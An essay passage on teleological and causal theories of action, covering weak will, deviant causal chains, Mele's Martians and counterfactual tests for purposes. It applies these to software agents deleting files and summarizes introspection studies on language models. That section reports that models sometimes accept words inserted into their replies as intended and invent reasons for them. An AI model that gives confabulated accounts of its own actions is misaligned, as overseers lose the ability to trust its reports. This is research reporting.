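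(R1) and (R2) require an agent's goals to be suitable and valuable, but several goals might qualify. In 2005 Sehon therefore added that the interpreter should look for the goal the behavior was *best* suited to achieve, and for the *most* valuable goal the agent could have been directing it at. The interpreter makes both judgments given a workable theory of the agent's mental states and circumstances.

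In *Actions, Reason Explanations, and Values*, Löhrer (2016) makes these superlatives the center of the theory. He holds that we explain an action by citing the value the agent was trying to realize. His model is Leibniz, who believed that the human will always tends toward what appears best to it. Franz Brentano offered a similar-sounding rule, to choose the best of the ends one can attain, but people can disobey a rule, whereas Leibniz thought no will could fail to follow this tendency. If Leibniz was right, the apparent best connects an action with the reason for it, as causation does in Davidson's theory.

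Löhrer tests the two instructions on a case in which someone makes a mistake. Sally has a philosophy paper due at once. She presses the cancel key on her laptop and deletes the file. Pressing the key was an excellent way to delete it, and we can imagine circumstances in which deletion was the most valuable thing she could have achieved by pressing that key. Taken alone, the instructions might imply that she meant to delete her paper. But people who have known Sally for years know that the paper mattered to her and that she isn't impulsive. It makes far more sense that she thought the key would save the file. Löhrer concludes that interpreters also need to be conservative. They should not accept a goal if it would force them to revise most of what they know about the person, complicate the story greatly, or see her as much less rational overall.

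Leibniz's principle looks too strong for human beings, who sometimes choose what they know to be the lesser good. Sehon's instructions don't depend on it. We look for the best goal that the behavior could serve, whether or not the person could have done something better. If someone eats a whole bag of cookies, satisfying hunger may be the best goal that eating them could serve, even if leaving them alone would have been much better.

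Löhrer also derives the claim that, other things equal, if an agent could have achieved a more valuable goal by the same action, she would have acted for that goal instead. This seems doubtful. Suppose a woman who jogs because she enjoys it learns that jogging will add years to her life. She may value those years more than the enjoyment and still jog for the enjoyment.

### Weak will and bad choices

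Sehon calls behavior rationalizable insofar as one can make sense of it as a suitable means to a goal worth having for the agent. This is a matter of degree. Josephine's trip upstairs makes excellent sense, a blush makes hardly any, and much human behavior falls in between. Physicists look for the simplest theory of the world with no guarantee that it will be simple, and similarly the theory that makes a person as rational as possible may still leave her fairly irrational. Sehon infers that being goal-directed is also a matter of degree. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, he says in the 2016 book that behavior fails to be an action to the degree that it is not rationalizable.

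One objection to this is that people who give in to temptation or make stupid choices seem to act just as much as anyone else. Sehon also equates goal-directed actions with free actions for which people are responsible, so he seems committed to excusing these people for their stupidity.

Sehon begins his reply with several cases of weak will. A man who wants to lose ten pounds has given up desserts, but he accepts a fruit tart at a special dinner. A woman whose body does not respond to leptin, a hormone that normally curbs hunger, eats a bag of cookies although she knows she has had enough. A drug addict injects himself before work, knowing that he will probably lose his job that day as a result. All three are trying to satisfy an urge, and because that is an intelligible goal, their behavior counts as action.

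They differ in how much better they could have done by their own standards, and in how they would have behaved had the facts been different. For the man with the tart, the choice was close even when judged from a calmer moment. The woman would have eaten the cookies almost regardless of how much she had already eaten or how bad they were for her. The addict would have taken the drug despite nearly any reason against it. Still, he would not have taken it without his urge, whereas someone struck by lightning would have collapsed whatever she wanted.

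Sehon also asked students in one of his classes to rate two cases on a five-point scale from completely free to completely unfree. One was a smoker who lights up against her own judgment, and the other was a person with the leptin problem who eats twenty cookies. In each case, 13 of the 18 students chose one of the three middle options. The poll covered only his own students, and it asked about freedom. Someone could agree that the smoker is only partly free and still insist that lighting the cigarette was entirely something she did.

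That distinction is hard to reject. An addict who measures out a dose and finds a vein is guiding his hands as purposefully as Josephine climbs the stairs. His behavior satisfies (R1) very well and does badly only on (R2), because of what he is pursuing. Sehon doubts that the aspects of rationality fit on a single scale, and he describes the woman's cookie-eating as less free but "still an action". Sehon could say that the addict's behavior is fully an action but less free, but he would then have to stop equating free actions with goal-directed ones.

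Bad choices made calmly and deliberately need a different reply. Jake owns a small factory and could install anti-pollution devices and still make a substantial profit. He decides not to, though he knows that this is wrong and that the pollution will badly damage the livelihood of poor fishing families downstream. If wrongdoing is a failure of rationality, Jake would seem less than free and partly excused.

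Sehon answers that Jake's choice fits his own beliefs and values, and that in one respect he would have been *less* rational if he had suddenly paid for the devices. Jake values the wrong things, so he isn't perfectly rational, but nobody is. We can call him free and hold him responsible without requiring perfect rationality, just as we can say that people believe something without requiring them to be absolutely certain of it. This keeps Jake from being excused in practice, but it doesn't quite remove the implication that he would have been slightly freer if he had been a better man.

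Another worry is that only coldly logical people, like Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*, would count as fully free. Sehon responds with the example of Huckleberry Finn, who writes a note revealing where the runaway slave Jim is. Huck believes it is his duty to send the note, but he tears it up, expecting to go to hell for it. Although Huck acts against his own judgment, Sehon counts him as at least as free as he would have been had he turned Jim in, because the value of what he does is plain to us and, on some level, to Huck. Sehon also cites Elliot, a patient of the neurologist Antonio Damasio. After brain surgery, Elliot still did well on tests of intellect but showed almost no emotion and kept making ruinous decisions. Sehon argues that a person without emotional reactions can't regularly pursue valuable goals.

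Sehon's verdicts on Jake and Huck are both plausible, but he reaches them by different standards. He counts Jake as free largely because Jake's action, though bad, agreed with his own judgment, and Huck as free because Huck's action was good, even though it conflicted with his judgment. Both standards have a place in Sehon's broad notion of rationality, and they give the same result for an errand like Josephine's. When they conflict, he offers no rule for weighing them, so two interpreters who both accept (R) could disagree about which theory makes the person more rational.

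## Whether the accounts remove the problem of deviant causal chains

Davidson's climber, whose wish to be rid of the man on his rope unnerves him until he loses his grip, is awkward for anyone who defines actions by their causes. Non-causalists often cite such cases as a reason to abandon the causal theory, and they believe that their own theories have nothing to fear from them. Their argument is short:

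1. A causal chain can be deviant only if action is defined as behavior with a certain kind of cause, because only then does anyone have to separate the right way of causing behavior from the wrong ways.
2. The teleological account defines action by the goal at which the agent directs the behavior, and not by its causes.
3. So deviant causal chains are no problem for the teleological account, and there is nothing to repair.

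The first premise is somewhat plausible. One event either causes another or it doesn't, and physics has no category of causes that went wrong. As Löhrer points out, people call a chain deviant only when they compare it with the course of events that someone intended or expected.

But the argument shows only that a non-causalist doesn't have to define "the right way". Any theory that doesn't define action by its causes avoids that task, even if it gets the climber's case wrong. The non-causal accounts still have to explain why the climber didn't let go intentionally.

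### The climber on non-causal terms

The climber does not meet Ginet's condition about intention, because he never intended that particular loosening of his hold to rid him of the other man. The loosening also did not begin with a volition (an act of willing), so on Ginet's account it was not an action of his.

This is the right result, but Ginet's account still requires a volition to cause the bodily movement, and that causal chain can be deviant too. Suppose a man with a numb arm wills to push a door open. The effort makes him grunt, the grunt startles his dog, and the dog knocks his arm against the door. His volition causes his arm to push the door, but he does not push it. Ginet therefore has to require that the volition cause the movement in a suitable way, and this requirement is much like the clause that Davidson despaired of completing.

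Sehon's account needs counterfactuals to exclude the climber, because principles (R1) and (R2) alone do not. Loosening his grip is an excellent way for him to get rid of the weight, and getting rid of it is of value to him. But if getting rid of the other man had required untying a knot, the climber's hands would still have shaken and the knot would have stayed tied.

Sehon's counterfactual test has to ask what the climber would have done at the moment he lost his grip. Suppose he has firmly decided to drop the man once they are past the next ledge, and the thought of it makes him lose his grip now. If dropping the man had required untying a knot, he would have untied it, but only after the ledge. A counterfactual of the kind Sehon wants is then true of the climber, although he didn't let go intentionally. But his hands would not have started on the knot at the moment he lost his grip, so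 the test gives the right answer when it asks about that moment.

Deviation can also occur after the agent has acted, as when the gunman's shot misses and stampedes the pigs. Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, describes another case. Andy, a terrible basketball player, flings the ball wildly at the hoop, intending that very movement to score. The ball veers off, but an onlooker falls over laughing and hits a switch, turning on a fan that blows the ball into the hoop. Barry offers this as a counterexample to Ginet because Andy has the intention that Ginet's account requires but doesn't score intentionally.

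The Andy case is not quite a counterexample to Ginet's condition, which concerns whether Andy threw the ball *in order to* score, and he did. But anyone who wants to explain why Andy didn't score intentionally has to consider how the ball got into the hoop. For this kind of deviation, non-causalists need the same repair that Davidson considered for the wild pigs case, and they have as much trouble stating it as he did.

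Another of Barry's cases is harder for Sehon's counterfactuals. Robyn's cat is sitting on her keyboard, and she is so afraid of it that there is less than a five percent chance she will bring herself to do anything. She decides to wave it off and, surprisingly, does. She clearly acts intentionally. Yet if moving the cat had required clapping instead, she would most likely have frozen. Sehon could reply that "other things equal" covers her courage, so we have to imagine her overcoming her fear as she actually did. This is reasonable, but the test then relies on something that happened on this one occasion, which a causal theorist will describe as her decision causing her hand to move.

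### Sehon against the repairs

Sehon's other argument from deviance is that causal theorists have failed to say what it is to cause an action in the right way. In a 1997 paper he examined two attempts, one by Alfred Mele and one by John Bishop and Christopher Peacocke, and concluded from their failure that explanations by purpose can't be reduced to explanations by cause.

Mele's proposal relies on proximal intentions, which are intentions to do something right now. Such an intention starts the movement directly and sustains it, so there should be no gap in the chain for nervousness to fill. In *Abweichende Kausalketten, abwegige Handlungsverläufe und die Rückkehr teleologischer Handlungserklärungen*, a German survey of the dispute, Löhrer (2006) reports Sehon's reply that the nervous chain has no gap either. Sehon's reason is that nervousness is also a physical state, and its effects reach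 the hand through nerves and muscles without interruption.

Mele later imagined beings, which he called Promethean agents, whose muscles move only when part of the brain sends them specific instructions. The brain sends these instructions when the agent forms a proximal intention. Nervousness contains no such instructions, so a Promethean climber either lets go of the rope on purpose or keeps hold of it.

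Löhrer lists several objections. Some choir singers hold their pitch only because the concert makes them tense, yet they sing intentionally. A pianist plays a very fast run intentionally without steering each finger. Neither example seems decisive. The singers' tension improves a performance that instructions to their muscles still produce, whereas the climber's hand opens without any such instruction. One instruction might cover the pianist's whole run.

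The more serious objection is to Mele's description of the right kind of causal chain as the "normal" one, in which the agent keeps control and guides the movement. The definition is circular if "normal" means "goal-directed", and if it means "usual", whether a movement counts as an action depends on statistics. Mele can specify the right route for Promethean agents because he designed them. To do the same for human beings, someone would have to identify the right signals without assuming that they are the ones by which a person guides her hand.

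Peacocke and Bishop required the behavior to be sensitive to what the agent intends, so that if the agent had intended a slightly different movement, a correspondingly different movement would have followed. A tremor fails this test, since the climber's hands would have shaken in much the same way whichever finger he had meant to lift first. But suppose someone else read a person's intentions and produced each movement she intended. Her movements could be just as sensitive to her intentions as if her own nerves had produced them, yet many people would doubt that she was moving her own body. One could add that the chain must not pass through anyone else's decisions, but this condition seems designed to exclude a single example.

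Bishop and Peacocke's sensitivity requirement closely resembles Sehon's own counterfactual test, so a sensitive mechanism of the wrong kind would be a problem for both. Sehon can't use such a case against Bishop and Peacocke without having to answer it himself.

Even if every repair fails, it doesn't follow that explanations by purpose are non-causal. For example, nobody can define "funny" in the language of physics, but funny jokes still cause laughter. Barry separates the claim that explanations of action cite the agent's goals or reasons as causes from the claim that we can define what a goal is without using notions like goal or reason. A causal theorist needs only the first claim, which Davidson held without the second. Sehon and Wilson reach a stronger conclusion partly because they understand explanations by purpose in a way that rules out such explanations also being causal, and their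 opponents need not accept this.

Barry goes further and argues that every case of causal deviance also involves what he calls teleological deviance, in which an agent's goals explain the behavior in the wrong way. He reasons that if the climber's intention caused his grip to loosen, then the climber's goal explains the loosening. Sehon should reject this step. The goal helps to explain the loosening as a cause would, by making the climber nervous, but his hands did not open *in order to* drop the man.

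### Norm and the Martians

Mele has a counterexample to Sehon in which the counterfactuals hold. Norm is about to climb a ladder to get his hat from the roof. Martians read his intentions, paralyze his body, and move it up the ladder exactly as he intends by sending electrical jolts to his muscles. If they detect any sign that he is about to change his mind, they give up control at once.

Climbing the ladder suits Norm's goal, the goal is of value to him, and if the hat had been in the cellar, the Martians would have taken him to the cellar. So Sehon's account seems to count the climb as Norm's action. Mele thinks Norm isn't acting at all, because the Martians are moving him.

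Sehon replies that Norm is acting, because if Norm had been about to squeeze a trigger and kill someone, we would hold him fully responsible for the death. A reviewer of Sehon's 2016 book answers that this reasoning can be reversed, since anyone who doubts that Norm squeezed the trigger will also doubt that he is responsible for its being squeezed. We might still blame Norm for what he intended, but that doesn't make the squeeze his action.

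Sehon's better argument is an analogy. Jane's right index finger is paralyzed, and doctors implant a tiny gadget that can move it in all the ways she used to. A second device in her brain detects when she is about to move the finger and alerts a computer, which makes the finger move just as she planned. Sehon says we would treat what Jane does with this finger like any other action of hers. If so, a movement can be an action even when the route from plan to movement is unusual, and Norm's case differs only in that its route is more unusual.

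The reviewer also resists this, using the example of a woman called Jaya whose intentions can't reach any of her muscles. When she intends to raise her hand, a computer raises it for her. The reviewer thinks that she acts in forming the intention, but that the computer is what raises her hand. This is hard to believe about a device that she uses every day. If she uses it to pick up her coffee, she is the one who has picked it up. The Martians are different because they decide each time whether to help. They are like a servant who fetches a hat for someone, who has not fetched it herself even if the servant obeys promptly.

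This case does not clearly support the causal theory. Barry says that the Martians' wish to help causes Norm's behavior and that Norm's goals have no causal role in it. But the Martians act on what they find in his mind, so his intention does help cause the climb, by a strange route. Causal theorists therefore have to decide whether it does so in the right way, and the causal theory does not settle this.

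The case is harder for Sehon if the Martians move Norm up the ladder before he has any desire or intention to climb it, though he would have formed one a moment later. Sehon grants that Norm isn't acting here, but denies that his account implies he is. Norm would be amazed to find his body walking to the ladder. We can't make sense of his amazement if we interpret him as climbing in order to get his hat, so by Sehon's principles we should not accept that interpretation.

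The reviewer gives two replies. First, people are sometimes amazed by what they are doing even when it makes sense. A man deep in thought notices that he is standing by the stove and has no idea why, but his wife knows why, because she has just baked cookies. Second, the reviewer offers a third version of the story, in which Norm already wants to climb the ladder but also wants to clean the garage. He would soon have decided to climb, but the Martians move him up the ladder before he decides. Now the climb serves a goal that Norm has. The reviewer expects that Sehon would have to count it as Norm's action, and asks how just adding a desire could turn a movement that the Martians produce into something Norm does.

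Sehon could also deny that Norm acts in the third version, because even a man who wants to climb a ladder would be startled to find himself on it before he had made up his mind. This verdict is probably right, but the counterfactuals no longer support it, since the Martians would have taken Norm wherever his hat was. The verdict then depends entirely on his surprise, which seems to be a symptom of something else, namely that the movement started before he had decided. The natural way to distinguish the three versions is to ask whether Norm's settling on the goal helped to set his body in motion, which is a question about causes. It did in the original story but not in the later two.

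Sehon might answer that Norm directs the climb in the original story but not in the others, and that this is a basic fact that needs no further explanation. The example doesn't refute this answer, but it is a little suspicious that the basic fact holds in exactly the cases where the causal connection is present. Mele was not persuaded by Sehon's replies. In a later chapter on Sehon's book, he maintains that the counterexample succeeds and defends his own work on deviant chains against Sehon's criticisms.

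### Löhrer's stalemate

In 2006, before he took Sehon's side, Löhrer judged that the dispute had reached a stalemate. Causal theorists have no causal notion of deviance, because nothing in the idea of a cause distinguishes deviant causal chains from normal ones. Teleologists have trouble weighing counterfactual situations. He thought the teleologists' criticisms of the causal theory were better than their defense of their own theory.

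Löhrer's concern is that people can pursue the same goal in many ways and use the same means for different goals. If someone departs from the usual way of pursuing a goal, an interpreter may not be able to tell whether the agent took a detour, made a mistake or had a different goal. His example is a government that claims to be bringing peace to a country by bombing it. This may be an unusual route to the peace that negotiators seek, or the government may be pursuing a different goal under the same name. Löhrer considered defining each goal partly by a standard way of achieving it, so that an interpreter could check whether an unusual route was still a version of the standard one. He conceded that this works mainly for fairly standardized activities that produce something, and that it is less clear how it would apply to meeting friends at a café.

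Causal theorists can't say what their central phrase means. The teleologists' difficulty is somewhat different, since they can say what they mean but sometimes can't tell whether it applies. By 2016 Löhrer had come to think that what interpreters already know about a person usually settles such doubts, and that where it doesn't, causal theorists are no better off, since they can't observe the chain from a person's brain states to her behavior.

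### A plan that was too long

Deviant chains are less of a problem for causal theorists when the agent is software, because engineers can inspect the chain. Suppose the agent with the nearly full disk is considering whether to delete the old export. It writes an enormous plan that ends by recommending deletion. Before the agent issues any command, the plan uses up the computer's memory, and the computer starts storing the overflow on the disk. This triggers a cleanup routine that engineers installed years ago, and the routine deletes the oldest file in the folder, which is the old export.

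The plan called for deleting the file and caused its deletion, but the agent did not delete it, any more than the climber let go on purpose. Three counterfactuals rule out the claim that the agent deleted the file in order to make room:

- If the plan had been equally long but had recommended *keeping* the file, the routine would have deleted the file anyway.
- If the plan had recommended deleting a newer file instead, the routine would still have deleted this one.
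- If the file had been locked, so that deleting it required unlocking it first, nothing would have unlocked it.

The plan affected the machine's behavior through its length, not its content. Engineers could confirm this by restoring the machine to its earlier state, replacing the plan with nonsense of the same length, and running it again. Nobody can run this test on the climber, because he can't be returned to his earlier state and given different thoughts.

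The deletion did have a purpose, because the engineers wrote the routine to free up space. An observer who says that the file disappeared "to free up space" is therefore right about the routine, but would be wrong to explain the deletion by the agent's goal, even though that goal was the same. Checking the deletion against (R1) and (R2) would not reveal the mistake, since it fits both. To find it, the observer has to ask whether the behavior would have followed the agent's goal or the routine's purpose if the two had differed.

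Suppose a less crude routine deletes whichever file the text in memory mentions most often. A plan to delete a newer file would now lead to that file's deletion, so the second counterfactual no longer holds. But a long argument for keeping a file would still lead the routine to delete it. Suppose next that the routine reads the plan and deletes whatever the plan recommends deleting, unlocking the file first if necessary. None of the three counterfactuals then holds, and the routine is much like the ordinary program that carries out an agent's commands.

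The series has no obvious point at which a freak accident turns into a normal action, which fits Sehon's view that being goal-directed is a matter of degree. A causal theorist can accept the series too, since at each step more of the plan's content helps to cause the outcome. Neither Sehon nor the causal theorist can easily say that the causal route itself separates the accident from the action, because the final version still runs through a cleanup routine.

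### The program as a finger

Every software agent depends on something like Jane's gadget, namely the program that carries out the model's commands. If the movements of Jane's finger were not her actions, then software agents would never have deleted anything and would at most have written commands.

The comparison is imperfect because Jane's device detects what she is about to do, whereas the program reads a finished command. In this respect the agent is more like a person who deletes a file by typing a command that the operating system carries out. Nobody doubts that this person deleted the file. So the fact that a program carries out the agent's command is no reason to deny that the agent deleted the file, provided that issuing the command was itself something the agent did.

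Many agents need a user's permission before running a command. The user is then closer to the Martians, since she can read the command and refuse it. If she reads it and approves, it seems more accurate to say that the agent proposed the deletion and she authorized it. But if she approves everything without looking, she functions as part of the gadget.

### Words the model didn't choose

Sehon used Norm's bafflement as evidence that Norm was not acting. Researchers have run a comparable test on language models by inserting a word into a model's reply and then asking the model whether it had meant to say that word. Anthropic announced the results in *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025), and Lindsey describes the experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026).

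Lindsey showed a model a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind. He then filled in a random word, such as "bread", as the model's reply. In the next turn he asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?" Models typically said it was an accident.

The models could have worked this out just by rereading the conversation and noticing that "bread" was an unlikely reply. A word like "bread" produces a characteristic pattern in the numbers a model computes. To test for another explanation, Lindsey added the inserted word's pattern while the model was reading the original sentence, before the reply. Claude Opus 4.1 then accepted the word as intended more often, and sometimes invented a reason why it had come to mind.

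Lindsey ran the test on 50 random pairs of sentences and words under three conditions: no added pattern, the pattern for the inserted word, and the pattern for an unrelated word. The last condition checked that the effect did not come from adding just any pattern. Adding the matching pattern *after* the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about it, did not have a similar effect. So the model's answer depended partly on its internal state before the reply, as one would expect if it were checking the word against something like an earlier intention. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, which newer models have since overtaken. He warns that abilities of this kind are highly unreliable and that the mechanism behind them may be shallow and narrow.

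The model that disowns "bread" resembles Norm, who is baffled to find himself on the ladder. The altered model does not disown the word. But Lindsey inserted it in both cases, and would have done so whatever the model had been about to say, so by Sehon's counterfactual test the word was not the model's doing in either case. Similarly, if Martians could give Norm a false memory of deciding to climb, they could remove his bafflement, but the climb still would not be his action. An agent's bafflement can therefore be evidence that it didn't act, but a lack of bafflement is only weak evidence that it did.

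The experiment also poses a difficulty for anyone who accepts Ginet's account without his requirement that actions have a certain feeling. If the added pattern amounted to an intention to say "bread", which is a large assumption, then the model had the intention and the word appeared, but the intention did nothing to produce it. Most people would say that the model didn't mean to say the word and only believed that it had meant to.

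In a later, related study, *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) found that models with public weights, after the later stages of training, largely settle on a topic before writing the first word of an answer to an open-ended question. If someone starts the answer on a different topic, the models' predictions about what comes next become less certain. The models could also report that someone had begun their reply for them, but these reports came from a separate mechanism that operated only just before the models had to judge. So a model may register a departure from its plan through one mechanism and answer questions about it through another. In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found that newer models sometimes recognize inserted text as not their own, but that their answers also depend on superficial cues such as formatting.

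In a companion experiment, Lindsey added a pattern to a model's internal states and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models. These models could detect that something was odd even when they couldn't reliably say what, and they tended to guess common, concrete words. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a model with 32 billion weights denied by default that anyone had injected a concept, even though its internal states showed clear signs of detecting one. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3 to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An interpreter who relied on this model's surprise, as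 Sehon relies on Norm's, would get a very different answer depending on what the model had just read.

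## Telling which of several purposes was the real one

Two purposes can make equally good sense of the same behavior. When the agent with the nearly full disk deletes an old file, it frees up space and also leaves the folder as tidy as its user likes it, so both goals satisfy Sehon's principles (R1) and (R2). People also often have several good reasons for what they do. A person can have a reason that would make sense of her action and yet not act for it, so Davidson's challenge is to say what connects the reason she did act on with her action. In *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, Fritts lays out Davidson's argument with the premise that causation is the best candidate for this connection, which means only that causation does better than its known rivals. Kietzmann (2022), in *Anscombe's and von Wright's non-causalist response to Davidson's challenge*, concludes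 that the argument is only a challenge to find a better candidate.

Queloz (2018), in *Davidsonian Causalism and Wittgensteinian Anti-Causalism*, divides the challenge into the questions of how we can tell which reason someone acted on and what makes it the reason they acted on. The answers can differ. A doctor can tell from a rash that a child has measles, but the virus is what makes it measles.

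Ginet answers that the agent's reason is the desire that, while acting, she intends her action to satisfy. Kietzmann finds another non-causal answer in Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that people know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. On this view, the agent's reason is the one that is part of this knowledge.

Queloz draws a third answer from an example of Wittgenstein's. Wittgenstein imagines walking by a river with his student James Taylor, who stretches out an arm and pushes him in. Taylor may have been pointing at something, or he may unconsciously hate Wittgenstein. If a church steeple was in view, and Taylor is truthful and has never shown any ill will, we conclude that he was pointing. Queloz generalizes that the real reason is the one that makes best sense of the whole pattern of what a person says and does. Capraru objects that similar views imply that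 everyone acts for the best of reasons, even people who put off their work or drink too much. Queloz tries to avoid this by counting only the weight that a reason has from the agent's own point of view.

Sehon's answer is the goal at which the agent directed her behavior, which counterfactuals reveal. If Amelie went to Chicago only to meet Carol, though she also had reason to meet Steve, then other things equal:

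- If Carol had been in Denver, Amelie would have gone to Denver.
- If Steve had been in Denver, Amelie would still have gone to Chicago.

These counterfactuals *redirect* a goal, by supposing that the agent would have had to act differently to achieve it. Others *remove* a goal, by supposing that nothing she did would have achieved it, as in "If Carol had been on a ship in the Atlantic, Amelie would have stayed at home." Sehon's general test redirects goals, while the best-known counterexamples to tests of this kind remove them.

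### Joe's radio

A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of Sehon's 2016 book describes Joe, who turns up his radio. He may have wanted to annoy his wife or to scare the cat. Suppose that he would have turned it up even if his wife had been out shopping. We would expect this if his purpose was to scare the cat, but also if he turned it up to annoy his wife and would have settled for scaring the cat in her absence.

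It works better here to change what would achieve each goal. Suppose that Joe's wife no longer minds loud music but can't stand opera, even when it is quiet, whereas the cat minds only loud noise. If Joe, knowing this, would have switched to quiet opera, he was trying to annoy his wife. If he would have turned up the volume anyway, his target was the cat. Because both are at home, Joe has no need to substitute one goal for the other.

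Joe's next actions are also evidence, and anyone in the room can observe them. If the cat bolts and he turns the radio back down while his wife goes on reading undisturbed, he probably did not turn it up to disturb her.

### Eggs, avocados and reasons in reserve

Fritts needs counterfactuals for her own non-causal theory. She explains an action by the larger activity to which it belongs, as cracking eggs belongs to making omelets. But someone who buys eggs may at the same time be making omelets for dinner, planning an Easter egg hunt and working on a philosophy paper that requires an experiment with eggs. To determine which activity the purchase belongs to, Fritts considers what the buyer would say if asked, and whether the buyer would put the eggs back if her partner phoned to say he no longer wanted omelets.

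She then raises a difficult case for her own view. A woman goes to an egg stand and says, sincerely, that she needs eggs for omelets. In fact she goes because she is attracted to the person who runs the stand. She would still have gone if she had known that this person would be away, because she did need the eggs. So the attraction seems not to have been her reason, although the example stipulates that it was.

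Fritts replies that the omelets were not the reason the woman acted on, so something besides the farmer's absence would have to change before she would go to the stand for that reason. Following Robert Stalnaker, Fritts takes a counterfactual to be true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half holds. She argues that nothing else is different in the nearest world where the farmer is away. The omelets remain a reason that the woman has but does not act on, and she stays at home.

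This reply depends on how one measures the nearness of possible worlds. David Lewis, whose account Fritts also cites, weighs violations of the laws of nature against how closely a world's facts match the actual ones. That standard seems to count against Fritts. The woman already believes that she is going for the omelets, so if she heard that the farmer was away, she would naturally go to the stand anyway. Keeping her at home would require a second departure from the actual world.

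Capraru offers a case that Fritts cannot answer this way. Every Thursday a supermarket sells avocados at a 30 percent discount, and a shopper goes there to buy some. He is also running out of Greek yogurt, but he never thinks about it, because he has already decided to go for the avocados. If a shipping problem had canceled the offer, he would have consulted his checklist, seen the yogurt on it and gone to the supermarket after all. The cancellation itself would have brought the yogurt to mind, so no further change is needed.

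Capraru uses this example against Fritts, and it is a weaker objection to Sehon. If a greengrocer had been selling the discounted avocados, the shopper would have gone to the greengrocer. If the greengrocer had been the one selling yogurt, he would still have gone to the supermarket, since he never thought of yogurt. Both counterfactuals correctly identify buying the avocados as his purpose.

The problem returns if we add that the shopper checks his list whenever the avocados are not in their usual place, and that running out of yogurt would then seem more urgent to him. If the greengrocer had been selling the avocados, the shopper would have gone to the supermarket for yogurt. Sehon can say that other things are no longer equal once the shopper checks his list. That seems right, but then we have to imagine the avocados somewhere else while the shopper's wish for them still governs where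 he walks. A causal theorist will say that this amounts to holding the cause of his behavior fixed.

### What makes the counterfactuals true

Even if the counterfactuals always pointed to the right goal, they might only be signs of it. Fritts reports that Sarah Paul raised this objection in a 2013 talk. Paul granted that a set of counterfactuals might *imply* that someone acted for a certain reason, but denied that it could be what makes this true. She argued that we expect one set of counterfactual behaviors rather than another because we are relying on causal processes. We expect Amelie would have followed Carol to Denver because we suppose her wish to see Carol would have caused her to go there too.

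Fritts replies that causal processes explain our expectations about counterfactuals but need not be what makes them true. Neither Stalnaker nor Lewis defines the nearness of possible worlds in terms of causal laws. This reply helps only partly, because their theories define what it is for a counterfactual to be true but don't explain what about Amelie makes the nearest world one in which she flies to Denver rather than staying at home.

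Sehon accepts that no counterfactual is "bare", meaning true without anything to make it true, and he answers that facts about purposes make these counterfactuals true. Amelie would have gone to Denver because she was directing her behavior at meeting Carol, and he sees no need to reduce this fact to anything that is not about purposes. For Sehon, the direction of her behavior underlies the counterfactuals as the virus underlies the rash.

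The reviewer thinks Joe's case counts against this. If Joe was trying to annoy his wife, but would have turned up the radio in her absence to scare the cat, then that counterfactual is true because of a reason he had but was not acting on. Sehon can accept this, since he need not claim that Joe's actual goal accounts for everything Joe would have done in other circumstances. But an interpreter then has to discount the counterfactuals that depend on reasons Joe was not acting on, and it is hard to identify these without already knowing which reason he acted on.

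Sehon's reply is not circular, but it explains little. We can explain why a glass would break if dropped by saying that it is fragile, and a physicist can then explain what in its structure makes it fragile. Sehon thinks there is nothing comparable to look for in the case of purposes. Davidson's answer, that the reason caused the action in the right way, is also incomplete, but it at least suggests where to look for the rest.

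The two answers may also be closer than they seem. Capraru points out that on several theories of causation, a cause is something that makes a certain kind of difference. On the interventionist theory, for example, one thing causes another if, roughly, changing the first from outside would change the second. If someone removed Amelie's wish to see Carol and changed nothing else, she would not travel, so on this theory the wish is a cause of her journey. Counterfactuals that reveal a purpose would then often reveal a cause as well. Fritts, answering a related objection by Bradford Skow, says that causal theorists of action usually mean something stronger by "cause", something that *produces* its effect. She adds that even if a reason does cause an action, it may explain the action in some other way. So how far Sehon's evidence supports his opponents depends on what causation is.

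### Four hundred runs of the same job

With software, people can observe much of what they can only imagine in Joe's case. Suppose engineers have two agents, A and B, with different weights. They ask each agent to merge the sales records 100 times in each of four conditions, and count how often it deletes the old file. The numbers are invented.

| Condition | Deletions by A | Deletions by B |
|---|---|---|
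| Disk nearly full, tidy-minded user | 92 | 92 |
| Disk nearly full, user indifferent to tidiness | 90 | 90 |
| Plenty of space, tidy-minded user | 7 | 88 |
| Plenty of space, user indifferent to tidiness | 5 | 5 |

For agent A, a full disk adds 85 deletions per hundred runs, whichever user it has. A tidy-minded user adds two, which could easily be chance. So if A deletes the file when the disk is full, "to free up space" is the better explanation, though it may be wrong about a particular run. With a tidy-minded user, A deletes the file in 7 runs out of 100 even when there is plenty of room, so about 7 of the 92 deletions when the disk is full, or one in thirteen, might have happened without the shortage of space.

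Agent B is like Joe. Either a full disk or a user who likes things tidy is enough to make it delete the file nearly every time. Both were present in the original run, so removing either one makes almost no difference. B may have deleted the file for both purposes, or for only one of them when the other would have been enough, and we can't tell which from the four numbers.

The engineers could test B with a folder that sets the two goals against each other, containing one huge, neatly named file and a dozen tiny stray ones. Deleting the huge file frees a lot of space but does little for tidiness, while deleting the stray ones tidies the folder but frees little space. If B usually deletes the huge file and leaves the others, that suggests the purpose of the original deletion was to free disk space. The evidence is not conclusive, because the new folder forces B to choose between the goals and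 the old one did not.

Experiments of this sort have advantages over any that could be done with people. Engineers can restart an agent halfway through a run, keeping everything it has written so far and changing only the line that reports how much space is left, whereas nobody can return Joe or the climber to an earlier state. Since (R1) is relative to what an agent believes, changing this report is a better test than changing how much space the disk actually has.

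But the runs show how often an agent does something in a given situation, and the question was about a single run. Engineers who saved the random numbers from that run could replay it exactly, but if they alter a sentence, the scores change and the same random numbers may pick out different words. The result is a new run rather than the old one with one reason missing. Altering a sentence can also change more than one thing. A user who mentions tidiness may come across as fussy in general, and an agent might be reluctant to delete a fussy user's files without asking. Another ten thousand runs in the same four conditions would make B's numbers more precise but wouldn't make the purpose of the original run any clearer.

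### Measuring how well a goal fits

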